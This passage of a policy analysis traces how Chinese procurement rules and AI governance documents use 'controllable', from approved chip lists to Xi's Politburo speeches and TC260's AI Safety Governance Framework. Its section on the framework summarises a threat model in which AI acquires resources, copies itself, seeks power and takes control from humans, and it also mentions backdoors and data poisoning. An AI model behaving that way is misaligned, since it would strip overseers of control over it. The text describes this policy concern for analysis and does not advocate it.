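All 18 processors on the first list came from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium, which are both subject to American export restrictions. Certifying the supply of a blacklisted company makes some sense because it has already had to manage without many American suppliers, so the US government has less left to withhold. The approved operating systems, including versions of Kylin and UnionTech's UOS, all derive from Linux, whose code anyone may use and modify.

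### What happened to Intel, AMD and Windows

No Intel, AMD or Microsoft product was on the list. Verdict reports that guidelines issued with the list require government agencies above the township level to give priority to "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. This is weaker than a ban, but a procurement official in Shenzhen told the Financial Times in early 2024 that buyers now had to register and explain any purchase of foreign processors. The central government's purchasing office said departments could continue to make limited purchases of computers with Intel and AMD chips if they followed the procedures.

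The government's procurement standard for operating systems, *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）* (2023), adds another obstacle. A starred item requires versions of a system built from the same source code to run on five processor architectures. Two of the five, LoongArch and SW64, are Chinese, and Microsoft does not make Windows for either. Windows would therefore fail the requirement, even though it does not mention nationality. The standard does let buyers specify which architectures they need, so an office with only Intel-compatible machines could avoid this obstacle.

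Officials explained in an August 2023 draft of the standard that buyers must include the starred items in their requirements. A supplier would normally only have to promise compliance when bidding, and the buyer would check the product on delivery.

The effect on ordinary offices was gradual. Lao Zhangcheng, who was buying 16 fully Chinese computers for an organisation under the transport bureau in Shaoxing, said colleagues would have to get used to domestic operating systems. They could still use the old Windows machines in some situations.

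China accounted for 27 percent of Intel's $54 billion in sales in 2023, or about $14.6 billion, and for 15 percent of AMD's $23 billion. These figures include private customers, but the guidelines threatened only sales to the public sector. Microsoft depended less on China, which provided about 1.5 percent of its revenue, according to what its president told the US Congress.

### How much state bodies and companies have replaced

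Figures on replacement exist for some sectors and types of product, but they measure different things.

| Sector or product | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party and government offices | Several million Chinese processors by early 2022 | Deliveries, not the share of machines replaced | Industry survey |
| Central state-owned companies | 56 percent, against 31 percent of China's 500 largest companies | Customers of Inspur, a Chinese server maker | Ding |
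| Databases | More than half of a $6.3 billion market in 2022 | Sales by Chinese suppliers | Lin |
| Business-management software | 40 percent by 2021 | Market share of one Chinese company, Yonyou | Lin |
| Mid- to high-end business-management and design software | Below 25 percent | Share of Chinese products across all companies | Ding |

Any one of these numbers can mislead if quoted alone. The two rows on business-management software show that a Chinese company can lead the market while foreign products still dominate its more demanding part. The Inspur figures suggest that state-owned companies have gone further than others in buying domestic products. But Inspur has built many of its servers around Intel processors, so a state company could buy from it and still depend on an American chip.

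Hardware has been easier to replace than software. Liu Kai, a venture capitalist quoted by Ding, explains that employees' habits matter a great deal in software, whereas buyers judge hardware by firmer performance indicators. An accountant notices a new accounting program immediately but may never see the server it runs on. This may be why officials replaced foreign hardware first and business software later.

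The industry survey's examples from 2022 show that the work was still at an early stage in some sectors. Bank of Guiyang had begun to move core systems onto Chinese processors. Telecoms companies had equipped shops in three cities in Zhejiang, and hospitals in Beijing, Hunan and Shanxi were using self-service machines with Chinese chips. These examples do not show what share of foreign technology had been replaced. Analysts at Zheshang Securities estimated in 2024 that the government, the Party and eight major industries would need to spend 660 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2023 and 2027. A chip analyst at Bernstein expected Xinchuang servers to make up 23 percent of all servers shipped in China in 2026.

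### AI chips join the lists

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list. They were the first domestic AI chips on the list, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*, and were reportedly added before Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China on 8 December. The ministry was to distribute the list to other ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions (Tom's Hardware, *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*). Like Document 79, the list is known from press reports.

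The published evaluation followed on 26 May 2026, when the Evaluation Center and a second state body, which tests technology for protecting state secrets, announced results for "AI training and inference chips" as a separate category. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, names nine chips from seven companies:

- **Huawei's HiSilicon:** Ascend 310 and Ascend 910
- **Alibaba's T-Head:** Zhenwu M530 and M890
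- **Biren:** Biren 166
- **Hygon:** DCU-3G
- **Iluvatar CoreX:** KCC-V100X
- **MetaX:** MXC600
- **Moore Threads:** PH100

All nine received Level I, and DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) notes that the testers had announced no higher grade for any AI chip. Cambricon was missing, although it had been on the list reported in December. The two lists are separate mechanisms, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*, and companies can choose whether to submit a product for testing, so Cambricon's absence does not prove that it failed.

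The same testing body applied to AI chips an evaluation it had developed for processors and operating systems. This is firmer evidence of a link between the older policy and AI than shared vocabulary would be. Four days earlier, on 22 May, Li Chao, a spokesman for the state planning commission, had used both of the older phrases for AI, according to the industry bulletin 网信产业动态周报. He said the commission's approach to AI had always been "secure and controllable" (安全可控). He added that it was guiding developers of Chinese AI models to adapt them to Chinese chips, and ensuring that AI was "indigenous and controllable" (自主可控) and developed for good.

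The commission had helped issue the 2014 bank rules, which used the same two phrases. But the link is to AI hardware, since the testers certified processors, and a certificate for an Ascend 910 does not cover the behaviour of a model that runs on it. Li Chao's mention of developing AI "for good" suggests some wider concern, though the only concrete measure in the reported remarks is the adaptation to Chinese chips.

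Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in China in 2025, about 41 percent of the total, and Huawei shipped roughly half of those. Tom's Hardware reports that the certified companies compete for limited production capacity at SMIC, so approval may bring them more orders than they can fill. China may also depend on foreign software. Ding cites a 2021 survey of computer vision workers in which over 70 percent used PyTorch, a programming framework from Facebook, and only 6.5 percent had used a Chinese one. PyTorch is much harder to withdraw than a chip because it is open source, but Chinese chipmakers still have to make their products work with it.

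The lists have not ended public purchases of foreign AI chips, though separate guidance restricts the use of such chips in state-funded data centres. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, bought two Nvidia H200s for 874,700 yuan, according to procurement records described in *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). The next month China Telecom, a state-owned company, was seeking bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026) presented the tender as a practical test of Chinese technology.

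### Which products count as Chinese

Ding argues that China's self-sufficiency is hard to judge because there is no clear measure of what counts as "indigenous". The best-known target was for China to produce 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025. Chips that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC made in China counted towards it, although these companies have no commitment to Chinese self-reliance. Even the United States, with 11 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019 and 25 percent of chip sales, would have missed such a target.

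Processors with licensed foreign architectures are a good test of this argument. China's approved processors use architectures from Intel (x86), the British company Arm, and Chinese developers. Phytium has a permanent licence for a foreign architecture, but it designs its own processor cores and had its D2000 chip made with a Chinese manufacturing process. Hygon began with a core design from AMD. Loongson created its own architecture, LoongArch, with nearly 2,000 instructions.

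Only Loongson qualifies as indigenous if the term means owning the architecture. Phytium also qualifies if it means designing the core, and whether Hygon does depends on how much of AMD's design its engineers have replaced. Phytium's permanent licence covers the version of the architecture it already has, but not the next one. Manufacturing is a separate problem for all three, and the industry survey found that it, rather than design, was China's main weakness in advanced chips.

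Most existing software was written for x86 or Arm, so Loongson's independence means it has to translate that software or persuade developers to adapt it. According to the survey, the six main Chinese processor brands use four architectures between them, and the expense of adapting software to each is a serious problem.

Ding's objection is a small problem for purchasing, because buyers can use the lists to see which products are approved without having to define "indigenous". It is a much bigger problem for replacement rates based on the lists. An office that replaces 100 Intel computers with 100 that use approved Chinese x86 processors could report complete replacement, even though all its software would still depend on an architecture that American companies control.

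The nationality of the manufacturer is no clearer. In 2015 Alibaba's chairman, Jack Ma, complained that mainland China treated the company as foreign-invested while the US commerce secretary called it Chinese. Foreigners had invested in it through an offshore company, a common arrangement among Chinese internet firms. Two of Alibaba's chips nevertheless passed the 2026 evaluation, which would make sense if the testers care most about where a company does its work. Article 21 of the 2007 rules, by contrast, required Chinese investment in the manufacturer.

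Other recent procurement rules also favour location over ownership. Since January 2026, public buyers have given domestic products a 20 percent price advantage, so they evaluate a Chinese-made computer offered at 5,000 yuan as if it cost 4,000. ReConnect China, a European research project, notes that the rules also cover foreign-invested companies. In June 2026 China barred government purchases of products from 46 American companies but exempted US-invested firms operating in China (Hsiao 2026, *China bars govt purchases of products from 46 US firms*).

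A foreign government can still restrict suppliers that produce in China. After Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, foreign chipmakers with plants in China relied on one-year exemptions, which Ding warned the United States might not renew.

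## The 2017 AI plan and Xi Jinping's Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

Chinese AI policy had its own formula containing the word "controllable" eight years before AI chips were added to a procurement list. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for "secure, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) development of AI. Xi Jinping used the same three adjectives when the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, studied AI in October 2018 and April 2025. Each time, the formula appeared in a passage about risk. The passages about chips and software used different wording, which by 2025 included "indigenous and controllable" (自主可控).

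### Three uses of "controllable" in the 2017 plan

The State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is now better known as the "New Generation" plan, the title in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It is mostly about growth, with targets for a core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan by 2020 and over 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes the next few years as a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation. The science ministry coordinated the work, and the Cyberspace Administration had only a marginal role.

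The word *kekong* ("controllable") occurs three times in the plan's Chinese text:

| Part of the plan | Phrase | What should be controllable | Subjects nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Strategic situation | 安全、可靠、可控 ("secure, reliable and controllable") | The development of AI | Jobs, law, ethics, privacy, international norms |
| II. Overall requirements | 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") | Applications of AI | Long-term research, technological leadership |
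| V. Supporting measures | 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") | The development of AI | National security, secrecy, jobs, ethics, testing of algorithms |

The drafters first use the phrase in a paragraph on the uncertainties of AI. They warn that AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. They say officials should therefore try to prevent harm and minimize the risks. None of these dangers depends on whether the technology is Chinese or foreign.

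The second use is the hardest to classify. China is to lead in theory, occupy the "commanding heights" in technology, and keep applications secure and controllable. The first two aims concern rivalry with other countries, but "secure and controllable" describes only the third. A drafter thinking of foreign suppliers would more naturally have applied the phrase to the technology, as the National Security Law does. But an electricity company's AI application could also be insecure because of who made its chips, so the phrase could still refer to supply chains.

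The third use comes in a section on supervising and evaluating AI. The section begins with AI's effects on national security and state secrets, then directs officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the longer term, to keep AI's development within a "secure and controllable" range. Officials are also to supervise both the design and use of algorithms, and to develop ways of measuring a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty, potential economic impact and interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why it produced a result. The list doesn't include a product's origin or continuity of supply, which evaluators would score under the national standard issued a year later.

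None of the three uses is in a passage about technology supply, but the plan fits the system-control reading only loosely. Two of them refer to government control over the development of AI as a whole. This differs from control over individual systems, because an AI system could obey every instruction and still cause the unemployment that the drafters feared. According to Carnegie, Chinese leaders at the time understood AI mainly through particular applications, such as computer vision for surveillance and speech recognition. The plan comes closest to the idea of AI escaping human direction when it lists "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems that China should study with other countries. The plan does not explain the term, which presumably refers to robots that turn against human purposes.

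### How the plan treats chips and software

The 2017 AI plan acknowledges that China lags well behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, software and components. This passage omits the word *kekong* ("controllable"), which a reader familiar with the 2014 bank rules would expect to find there, and the phrase "indigenous and controllable" appears nowhere in the plan.

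The 2017 plan still aims to replace foreign technology. It calls for breakthroughs in graphics processors, the chips on which companies train most AI models, and for operating systems and databases designed for AI. It also directs support for AI hardware and software through an existing state project for core electronic components, high-end general-purpose chips and basic software. That project came from the science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020, which the "indigenous innovation" campaign was meant to carry out. AI policy therefore inherited this project from IT indigenization.

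The plan was nonetheless fairly open to dealings with foreign companies. Chinese AI companies were to buy and invest in firms abroad, and foreign companies were welcome to set up research centres in China. The United States had not yet cut ZTE off from American suppliers, and the drafters seem to have viewed the shortage of good chips mainly as a gap to close.

The drafters may also have avoided "indigenous and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*) because *zizhu* can mean "autonomous" as well. The plan usually uses it in that sense, as in "autonomous unmanned systems" and "autonomous learning". In a document about robots and self-driving cars, *zizhu kekong* could have sounded like a requirement that machines be both autonomous and under control. This is only a guess, and officials later used the phrase for AI despite the ambiguity.

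### The two Politburo sessions side by side

The Politburo holds a "collective study session" about every six weeks, where an outside expert lectures on one subject and Xi then gives a speech. The sessions are carefully rehearsed, and one professor who lectured in 2013 said the preparation took over three months, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Leaders use the sessions mainly to settle and broadcast Xi's views, not to work out new policy, according to the newsletter. Officials sometimes quote Xi's remarks in later documents, as the industry ministry did in its 2021 guidance on blockchain, so a phrase from a session can matter a great deal to lower officials even if it contains nothing new.

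The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. The public accounts are reports by the Xinhua news agency. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the first report in English, and CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* gives the second in Chinese and English.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
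| Aim for supply | Core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | An "indigenous and controllable" (自主可控) system of basic AI software and hardware |
| Subjects nearby | Basic theory, original research, China's shortcomings | Basic research, high-end chips, basic software |
| Aim for risk | AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable" | AI that is "secure, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) |
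| Subjects nearby | Potential risks, the people's interests, national security, law and ethics | "Unprecedented" risks, law and ethics, monitoring, early warning, emergency response |

In 2018 Xi told scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI and wanted China to pay close attention to its weaknesses. In the same part of the speech, he demanded core technologies "in our own hands". The three-part formula comes two paragraphs later, after remarks on using AI in schools, hospitals, smart cities and policing. Xi called for analysing and preventing the risks of AI, then for research on legal, ethical and social questions.

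The 2025 report also separates supply from risk, but it is more specific about both. The supply passage now names high-end chips and basic software and uses the procurement phrase "indigenous and controllable". In a separate paragraph on risk, Xi calls for faster work on laws and ethical rules and for systems of "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Two paragraphs on industry, data, funding and education come between this paragraph and the remarks on chips.

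In 2017 the State Council wanted the *development* of AI to be secure, reliable and controllable, but in both of Xi's speeches the adjectives describe AI itself, which is closer to the system-control reading.

English translations can hide the contrast between the two phrases. CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) calls for an "autonomously controllable" software and hardware system. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* uses "self-controlled", although it explains that Xi was essentially calling for independence from foreign suppliers. A reader who saw only the translated adjective might think it described an AI that controls itself. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments on the session, the editor Graham Webster notes that *zizhu* here clearly means "independent of problematic foreign dependencies or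 interference".

### Do the two phrases do different work?

In one 2025 speech, Xi used "indigenous and controllable" for hardware and "secure, reliable and controllable" for AI. China needs engineers, factories and money to achieve the first, and laws, monitoring and people ready to respond to an emergency to achieve the second. These different measures, and the distance between the two phrases in the speech, suggest that Xi meant different things by them.

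At least one Party theorist also separates ethics from technology. In *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* (2024), Yang Xiujun, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, divides Xi's statements on AI into four groups: strategic opportunity, technological empowerment, ethical norms and people's livelihoods.

One weakness of the argument is that it relies on where words appear in a summary, since Xinhua did not publish a transcript of either speech. Xi may have explained at length that dependence on American chips was one of the main risks of AI, and an editor may have moved that to the passage on core technologies or cut it. The Party chooses the wording of such reports carefully, so the arrangement is good evidence of what it wanted officials to read, but weaker evidence of how Xi thinks about the subject.

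The 2018 passage also connects the formula with national security. Xi asked for controllable AI in the same sentence in which he wanted to "safeguard the interests of the people and national security". This gives some support to Matt Sheehan's view that the formula used to refer more to national security and sovereign control than to technical safety. The readout supports only the national security part of that view, because sovereign control of technology appears in a different passage. Since "national security" can include the Party's hold on power, Xi may also have been thinking of AI that spreads forbidden content or helps people organise. The 2025 risk paragraph does not mention national security.

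Journalists and officials do not always preserve the distinction. The South China Morning Post's *Develop and control*, a report on the 2018 session, began by saying that China must "develop, control and use" AI, and its summary stressed a firm grasp of core technologies. "Control" here could mean owning the technology or restraining it. In its August 2025 guidelines on spreading AI through the economy, the State Council put 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") at the end of a list of general requirements, after "open sharing", without explaining it. Li Chao of the state planning commission used both of the older phrases for AI in May 2026.

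Context sometimes helps clarify such a slogan. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) describes Chongqing's AI development system in six short phrases, from "innovation-driven" to "secure and controllable". The plan's goals for 2030 follow in nearly the same order: innovation, computing power and data, applications, industry, international cooperation, and finally a system of safety governance and regulation. "Secure and controllable" therefore seems to correspond to regulation, while computing power comes under a separate phrase, "support from the foundation". A city official could still cite the slogan to justify buying Chinese chips.

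### How specialists read the 2025 session

Specialists agreed more about the passage on supply than about the one on risk. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the demand for an "indigenous and controllable" base a direct response to American policies meant to isolate China from global AI development, and to the threat of falling behind, which Chinese leaders probably saw as existential. His explanation fits the change in wording since 2018, because Washington imposed its main restrictions on chip exports to China between the two sessions.

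Analysts disagreed about how much the risk passage had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted that China's leaders had never before called the risks "unprecedented", and that documents at this level usually give safety only a sentence or two. But they concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Helen Toner of CSET was struck mainly by how consistent the message was with earlier ones. The report did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks).

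The 2017 plan supports Toner, Wagner and Zhou's argument. The section that calls for AI to be "secure and controllable" also calls for a mechanism to monitor AI security and give early warning, and another part of the plan calls for solutions to emergencies in complex AI scenarios. These passages are precedents for Xi's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which ChinaTalk describes as much more specific than previous policy statements. By 2025 Xi had brought these scattered ideas together and endorsed them himself, which may matter more in the Chinese system than their originality.

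The measures around the formula also hint at its meaning. ChinaTalk compares them to a document that a new Chinese AI safety association circulated at a summit in Paris a few months earlier, which proposed early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines and in its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025. These comparisons point to AI safety and disaster management, and none involves procurement. However, Xi did not name a particular danger, and Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed the most extreme risks.

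ChinaTalk points out that Xi used the term "international public good" (国际公共产品) in the same speech to talk about the benefits of AI for other countries, especially poorer ones. Singer took the term to be "global public good" and thought Xi had borrowed it from a 2024 statement on AI safety by Chinese and foreign scientists. The scientists had meant that everyone gains when somebody makes AI safer. Even if Xi or a speechwriter did take the phrase from them, its meaning changed. The same could have happened to "controllable" if it passed from procurement into AI policy.

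Two other readings link supply and control more closely. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, reads "controllability", "self-reliance" and "grasping the initiative" as signs of pressure from American chip controls, among other causes. This is right for "indigenous and controllable", but Neville does not distinguish that phrase from "safe, reliable, and controllable". Johnson (2025) goes further in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, arguing that the Party wants control over everything from theory and chips to data and governance. Johnson interprets "safe, reliable, and controllable" as shaped by the Party's priorities for internal security and "political-military integration".

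Johnson may well be right that a single ambition lies behind both phrases, since a Party that wants to direct AI has reasons to want both Chinese chips and obedient models. But these are still different demands. Johnson's interpretation of the formula appears in a forecast about future regulation, with no separate evidence to support it. The 2025 text neither confirms this interpretation nor rules it out, because "controllable" AI could include AI that produces nothing the Party dislikes.

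### Does the AI formula descend from procurement policy?

When Xi applied the phrase "indigenous and controllable" to AI chips and basic software in 2025, both its meaning and the type of product were largely familiar. The phrase had described equipment in Chinese networks since 2003, and by 2015 researchers were applying it to the kind of computing that AI needs. A call for proposals from the state's 863 research programme, *国家高技术研究发展计划（863计划）2015年度项目申报指南*, required designs for a future supercomputer to use "indigenous and controllable" core components. Chen Zuoning, Wang Guangyi, Hu Sutai and colleagues (2015) complained in *大数据安全与自主可控* that the infrastructure behind China's big data industry was not indigenous and controllable enough.

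Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo that day, had a personal connection to earlier IT policy. He had been a chief scientist in the 863 programme and a member of the state's first expert advisory committee on informatization. This does not show that he suggested the phrase, which was by then common enough to have come from elsewhere.

The origin of the three-part formula is much less clear. The 2017 plan may not have been the first text to use it, since an earlier document on AI or another technology could easily contain the same three adjectives. The formula does not seem to have been standard in AI policy a year earlier. CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* describes a May 2016 plan as one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. In the Chinese version, the summary of the plan's goals calls for an AI industry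 that is innovative, open, and "green and secure" (绿色安全).

The argument that the AI plan's "secure and controllable" language came from procurement rests on timing and vocabulary. On 9 October 2016, nine months before the AI plan, the Politburo held a study session on making China a "cyber power". According to Dawn's *Xi says China must speed up plans for domestic network technology* (2016), Xi wanted to replace insecure internet technology with domestic alternatives more quickly. Caixin's *Xi Pushes for Homegrown Network Technology to Improve National Cybersecurity* (2016) also presents homegrown technology as a way to improve security. A commentary on the session in 浙江在线 (2016), a news site in Zhejiang province, quotes Xi's distinction between technology that China may import if it is "secure and controllable", technology it can import and improve, technology it can develop with others,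 and technology it must create alone. An official drafting the AI plan the following spring would almost certainly have known the phrase in this sense.

Procurement officials also used "secure and reliable" (安全可靠), which Zhao Zeliang treated in 2016 as a synonym for the "controllable" terms. Together, "secure and reliable" and "secure and controllable" contain exactly the three adjectives in the AI formula. The overlap suggests that the formula may have come from procurement language, but 安全可靠 can equally mean "safe and reliable" and is also an ordinary way to describe a bridge or a power station.

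Information security is another possible source. *网络空间安全产业发展研究* (An Da, Liang Zhihao and Xu Shouren, 2016) lists controllability (可控性) among the classic technical elements of information security, much as the post on Alibaba Cloud's site does. On the same page, it describes China's "indigenous and controllable" supply chain for security products. The paper thus uses *kekong* for both a property of systems and a feature of an industry, and the drafters of the AI plan could have had either use in mind.

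A shared author or a shared test would turn the inference into a documented link. The science ministry comes closest to being a shared author, because it helped issue the 2014 bank rules and the State Council placed the office responsible for carrying out the AI plan inside it. But the State Council issued the plan in its own name, and the published text does not show which official or ministry chose the adjectives. The plan's evaluation methods do not provide a shared test, because they do not cover suppliers. The certificates that AI chips received in 2026 came from a procurement test, but that test was not connected with the three-part formula.

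The older phrase also remained in use in its own field rather than turning into the new one. A government guide to the information industry for 2016 to 2020, *信息产业发展指南*, called for a "secure and controllable" industrial system that could compete internationally. In 2019 Xi told the organisers of China's cybersecurity week to give equal weight to being "secure and controllable" and to open innovation. This instruction appears in a collection of Xi's statements on cyber policy that Sichuan University's propaganda department compiled that November. The collection includes the Politburo sessions on big data and blockchain, but its chronological list has no entry for the 2018 session on AI. The compilers may have overlooked it or considered AI a separate subject.

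The inference that the three-part formula came from procurement is therefore not a strong one. The formula's later history in AI policy is better documented. The office responsible for the 2017 plan set up a national committee on AI governance, which published principles on 17 June 2019 that aimed to make AI "secure, reliable and controllable" (安全可靠可控). The announcement of the principles changed the order to "secure, controllable and reliable" (安全可控可靠). Officials who regarded the formula as a fixed Party phrase would probably have kept the words in order, so two years after the plan it may still have been only a convenient description.

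## China's AI ethics norms and AI Safety Governance Framework

Since 2019, Chinese officials and engineers have explained in several documents what would make an AI system "controllable". The requirements are mostly for human supervision, meaning that people should be able to understand an AI system, overrule it and stop it. The most detailed is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that had earlier written the standard for scoring "secure and controllable" products. The framework lists interruptions to China's supply of chips and AI that escapes human control as separate risks.

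### The 2019 principles and the 2021 norms

In June 2019 the national committee on AI governance made 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") the fifth of its eight principles for responsible AI. The bank rules had used the same four characters, but the committee explained them without mentioning suppliers. It wrote that AI systems should resist interference and become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, so that people can gradually begin to audit, supervise, trace and trust them. The explanation is partly circular, since controllability is one of the qualities that make a system "secure and controllable". It also omits the ability to turn a system off, which is the most basic form of control.

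On 25 September 2021, the committee published a set of ethics norms titled *新一代人工智能伦理规范*. One of the six basic norms in Article 3 is to keep AI "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信). Under this norm, people should have full power to make their own decisions, and the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. The stated aim is that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese term for the power to decide, 自主决策权, contains *zizhu* (自主), which means "indigenous" in "indigenous and controllable" but here refers to people deciding for themselves.

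Article 3 gives these rights to "humans" (人类) without specifying which ones. If a hospital uses AI to assign beds, a patient could reasonably ask for a nurse to decide instead, and under Article 16, suppliers should offer simple ways to opt out. But if any patient could halt the whole system, other patients might suffer, so the right to halt it presumably belongs to the hospital. Under Article 17, suppliers should also be ready to help "relevant parties", which could include a regulator, intervene lawfully in a system.

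The norms have separate chapters on managing, developing, supplying and using AI. "Supply" (供应) here means producing, operating and selling AI. The four articles in that chapter cover fair competition, product quality, users' rights and emergencies. Unlike the procurement rules, they do not distinguish between Chinese and foreign technology.

The three rights in Article 3 somewhat resemble the user rights in the 2018 scoring standard. But that standard protected customers from a supplier's misconduct, while the ethics norms protect people from having to deal with AI at all. The committee may have borrowed the idea of user rights from procurement policy, but a right to choose is also common in consumer law, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a connection.

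### The 2023 Initiative

In October 2023, Xi Jinping presented this vocabulary to an international audience when China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in its overseas investment programme (Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, 2025). The Initiative calls for improving AI's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, according to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report by CAICT, a state research academy. The first three terms are the leadership's formula, to which the Initiative adds fairness.

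The Global AI Governance Initiative both calls on developers to keep AI under human control and, in a separate paragraph, opposes countries' use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the global AI supply chain. Neither paragraph includes a way to check compliance. TC260 wrote its framework to implement the Initiative, and the framework repeats the supply chain objection almost word for word.

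### Version 1.0

TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, with an official English text. The framework describes 26 risks in two categories. "Inherent" risks come from the technology, whether from models and algorithms (such as opaque reasoning and invented facts), data (such as leaks and poisoned training material) or AI systems (such as backdoors). "Application" risks come from how people use AI, and include cyberattacks, help with making weapons, propaganda and discrimination. A closing table matches each risk with technical measures and each group of risks with policies.

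The AI Safety Governance Framework lists supply chain disruption last among the risks from AI systems. It warns that "certain countries" may use technology barriers and export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Its list of application risks ends, under ethics, with AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". In this scenario, AI acquires resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks outside power and tries to take control from humans.

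| | Supply interruption | Uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Inherent risk, under AI systems | Application risk, under ethics |
| Source of the danger | Foreign governments | The AI itself |
| What China or humanity could lose | Chips, software and tools | Control over AI |
| Technical measure | Consider supply-chain security; track and repair flaws in products | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
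| Policies | Open-source technology, joint development of chips and software, more diverse sources | Management by risk level, traceability, training, public supervision, international cooperation |

The two entries have almost nothing in common. The English text does not use "controllable" or "controllability" when discussing supply. It does use "controllability" when advising organisations in key sectors to audit AI systems regularly for safety, reliability and controllability. These are the three qualities in the leadership's formula, presented here as things to check in a system already in operation.

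The separation is more significant because TC260 wrote the framework. In 2018 the same committee had treated continued supply as part of being "secure and controllable", so its AI drafters could have applied that label to the chip problem but did not. TC260's work on both subjects also provides the kind of institutional link that the 2017 AI plan lacks. But the committee did not carry over its scoring system, so an evaluator could not use the framework to calculate how "controllable" a model is from its supplier's intellectual property or the origin of its parts.

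The categories are weaker evidence of how much thought went into each risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework classes a foreign government's trade policy as an inherent risk of AI technology and AI that seizes power as a risk of its application, though the reverse would make at least as much sense. Some of the pairings of risks and measures in the closing table are also odd. For accidents with AI in fields such as driving and medicine, the only technical measure listed is tracing how customers use AI, to prevent its use in making weapons of mass destruction.

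The remedies also differ in how much they would help a company that can no longer buy chips. Repairing flaws in chips would not help, but diverse sources and jointly developed chips could. TC260 did not call for replacing foreign products with Chinese ones, although ministries were drawing up lists of approved domestic processors at the time. It may have avoided doing so because it was also publishing the document in English, much as a police official had advised it to avoid such wording in the 2018 standard. Version 1.0 is therefore a poor guide to how China wants to secure its chips, but it is good evidence that the drafters saw securing chips as a different problem from controlling AI.

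The technical measure for uncontrollable AI applies only to key sectors, such as government, critical information infrastructure and public safety. A model that copied itself out of a company's research servers might fall outside all of them. In more relevant parts of the framework, TC260 calls for emergency plans and drills, commercial products that can return to an earlier version, and research into how AI reaches decisions and how people can correct its errors. But the closing table lists the research as a response to ordinary flaws in models, and the emergency plans as a response to a group of risks that includes backdoors and supply chain problems.

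### How an electricity company would apply the advice

Suppose an electricity company uses AI to help balance its grid. If it followed TC260's advice for key sectors, it would first assess the long-term effects of relying on the AI. Its staff would supervise the system, record each decision they rejected and analyse why. They would also keep the ability to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

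Under a separate item, the company should strengthen its network and supply-chain security to make its data harder to steal and keep its business running without interruption. It might do this with spare servers and a second supplier. It would still need engineers who remember how to balance the grid without AI, though their skills could not stop a foreign government from blocking the next delivery of chips.

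TC260 advises AI providers to reserve a contractual right to correct or end a service when they detect misuse. This treats the supplier's power to intervene, an old fear in procurement, as a safety measure. But a supplier that can cut off a terrorist can technically cut off an electricity company too, so making AI easier to stop can make its users more dependent on the supplier.

### Version 2.0 and the loss of control

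TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre, also part of the Cyberspace Administration, organised the work. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in China Daily, reports that the framework's preface cites AI breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including reasoning models and small but capable open-source models.

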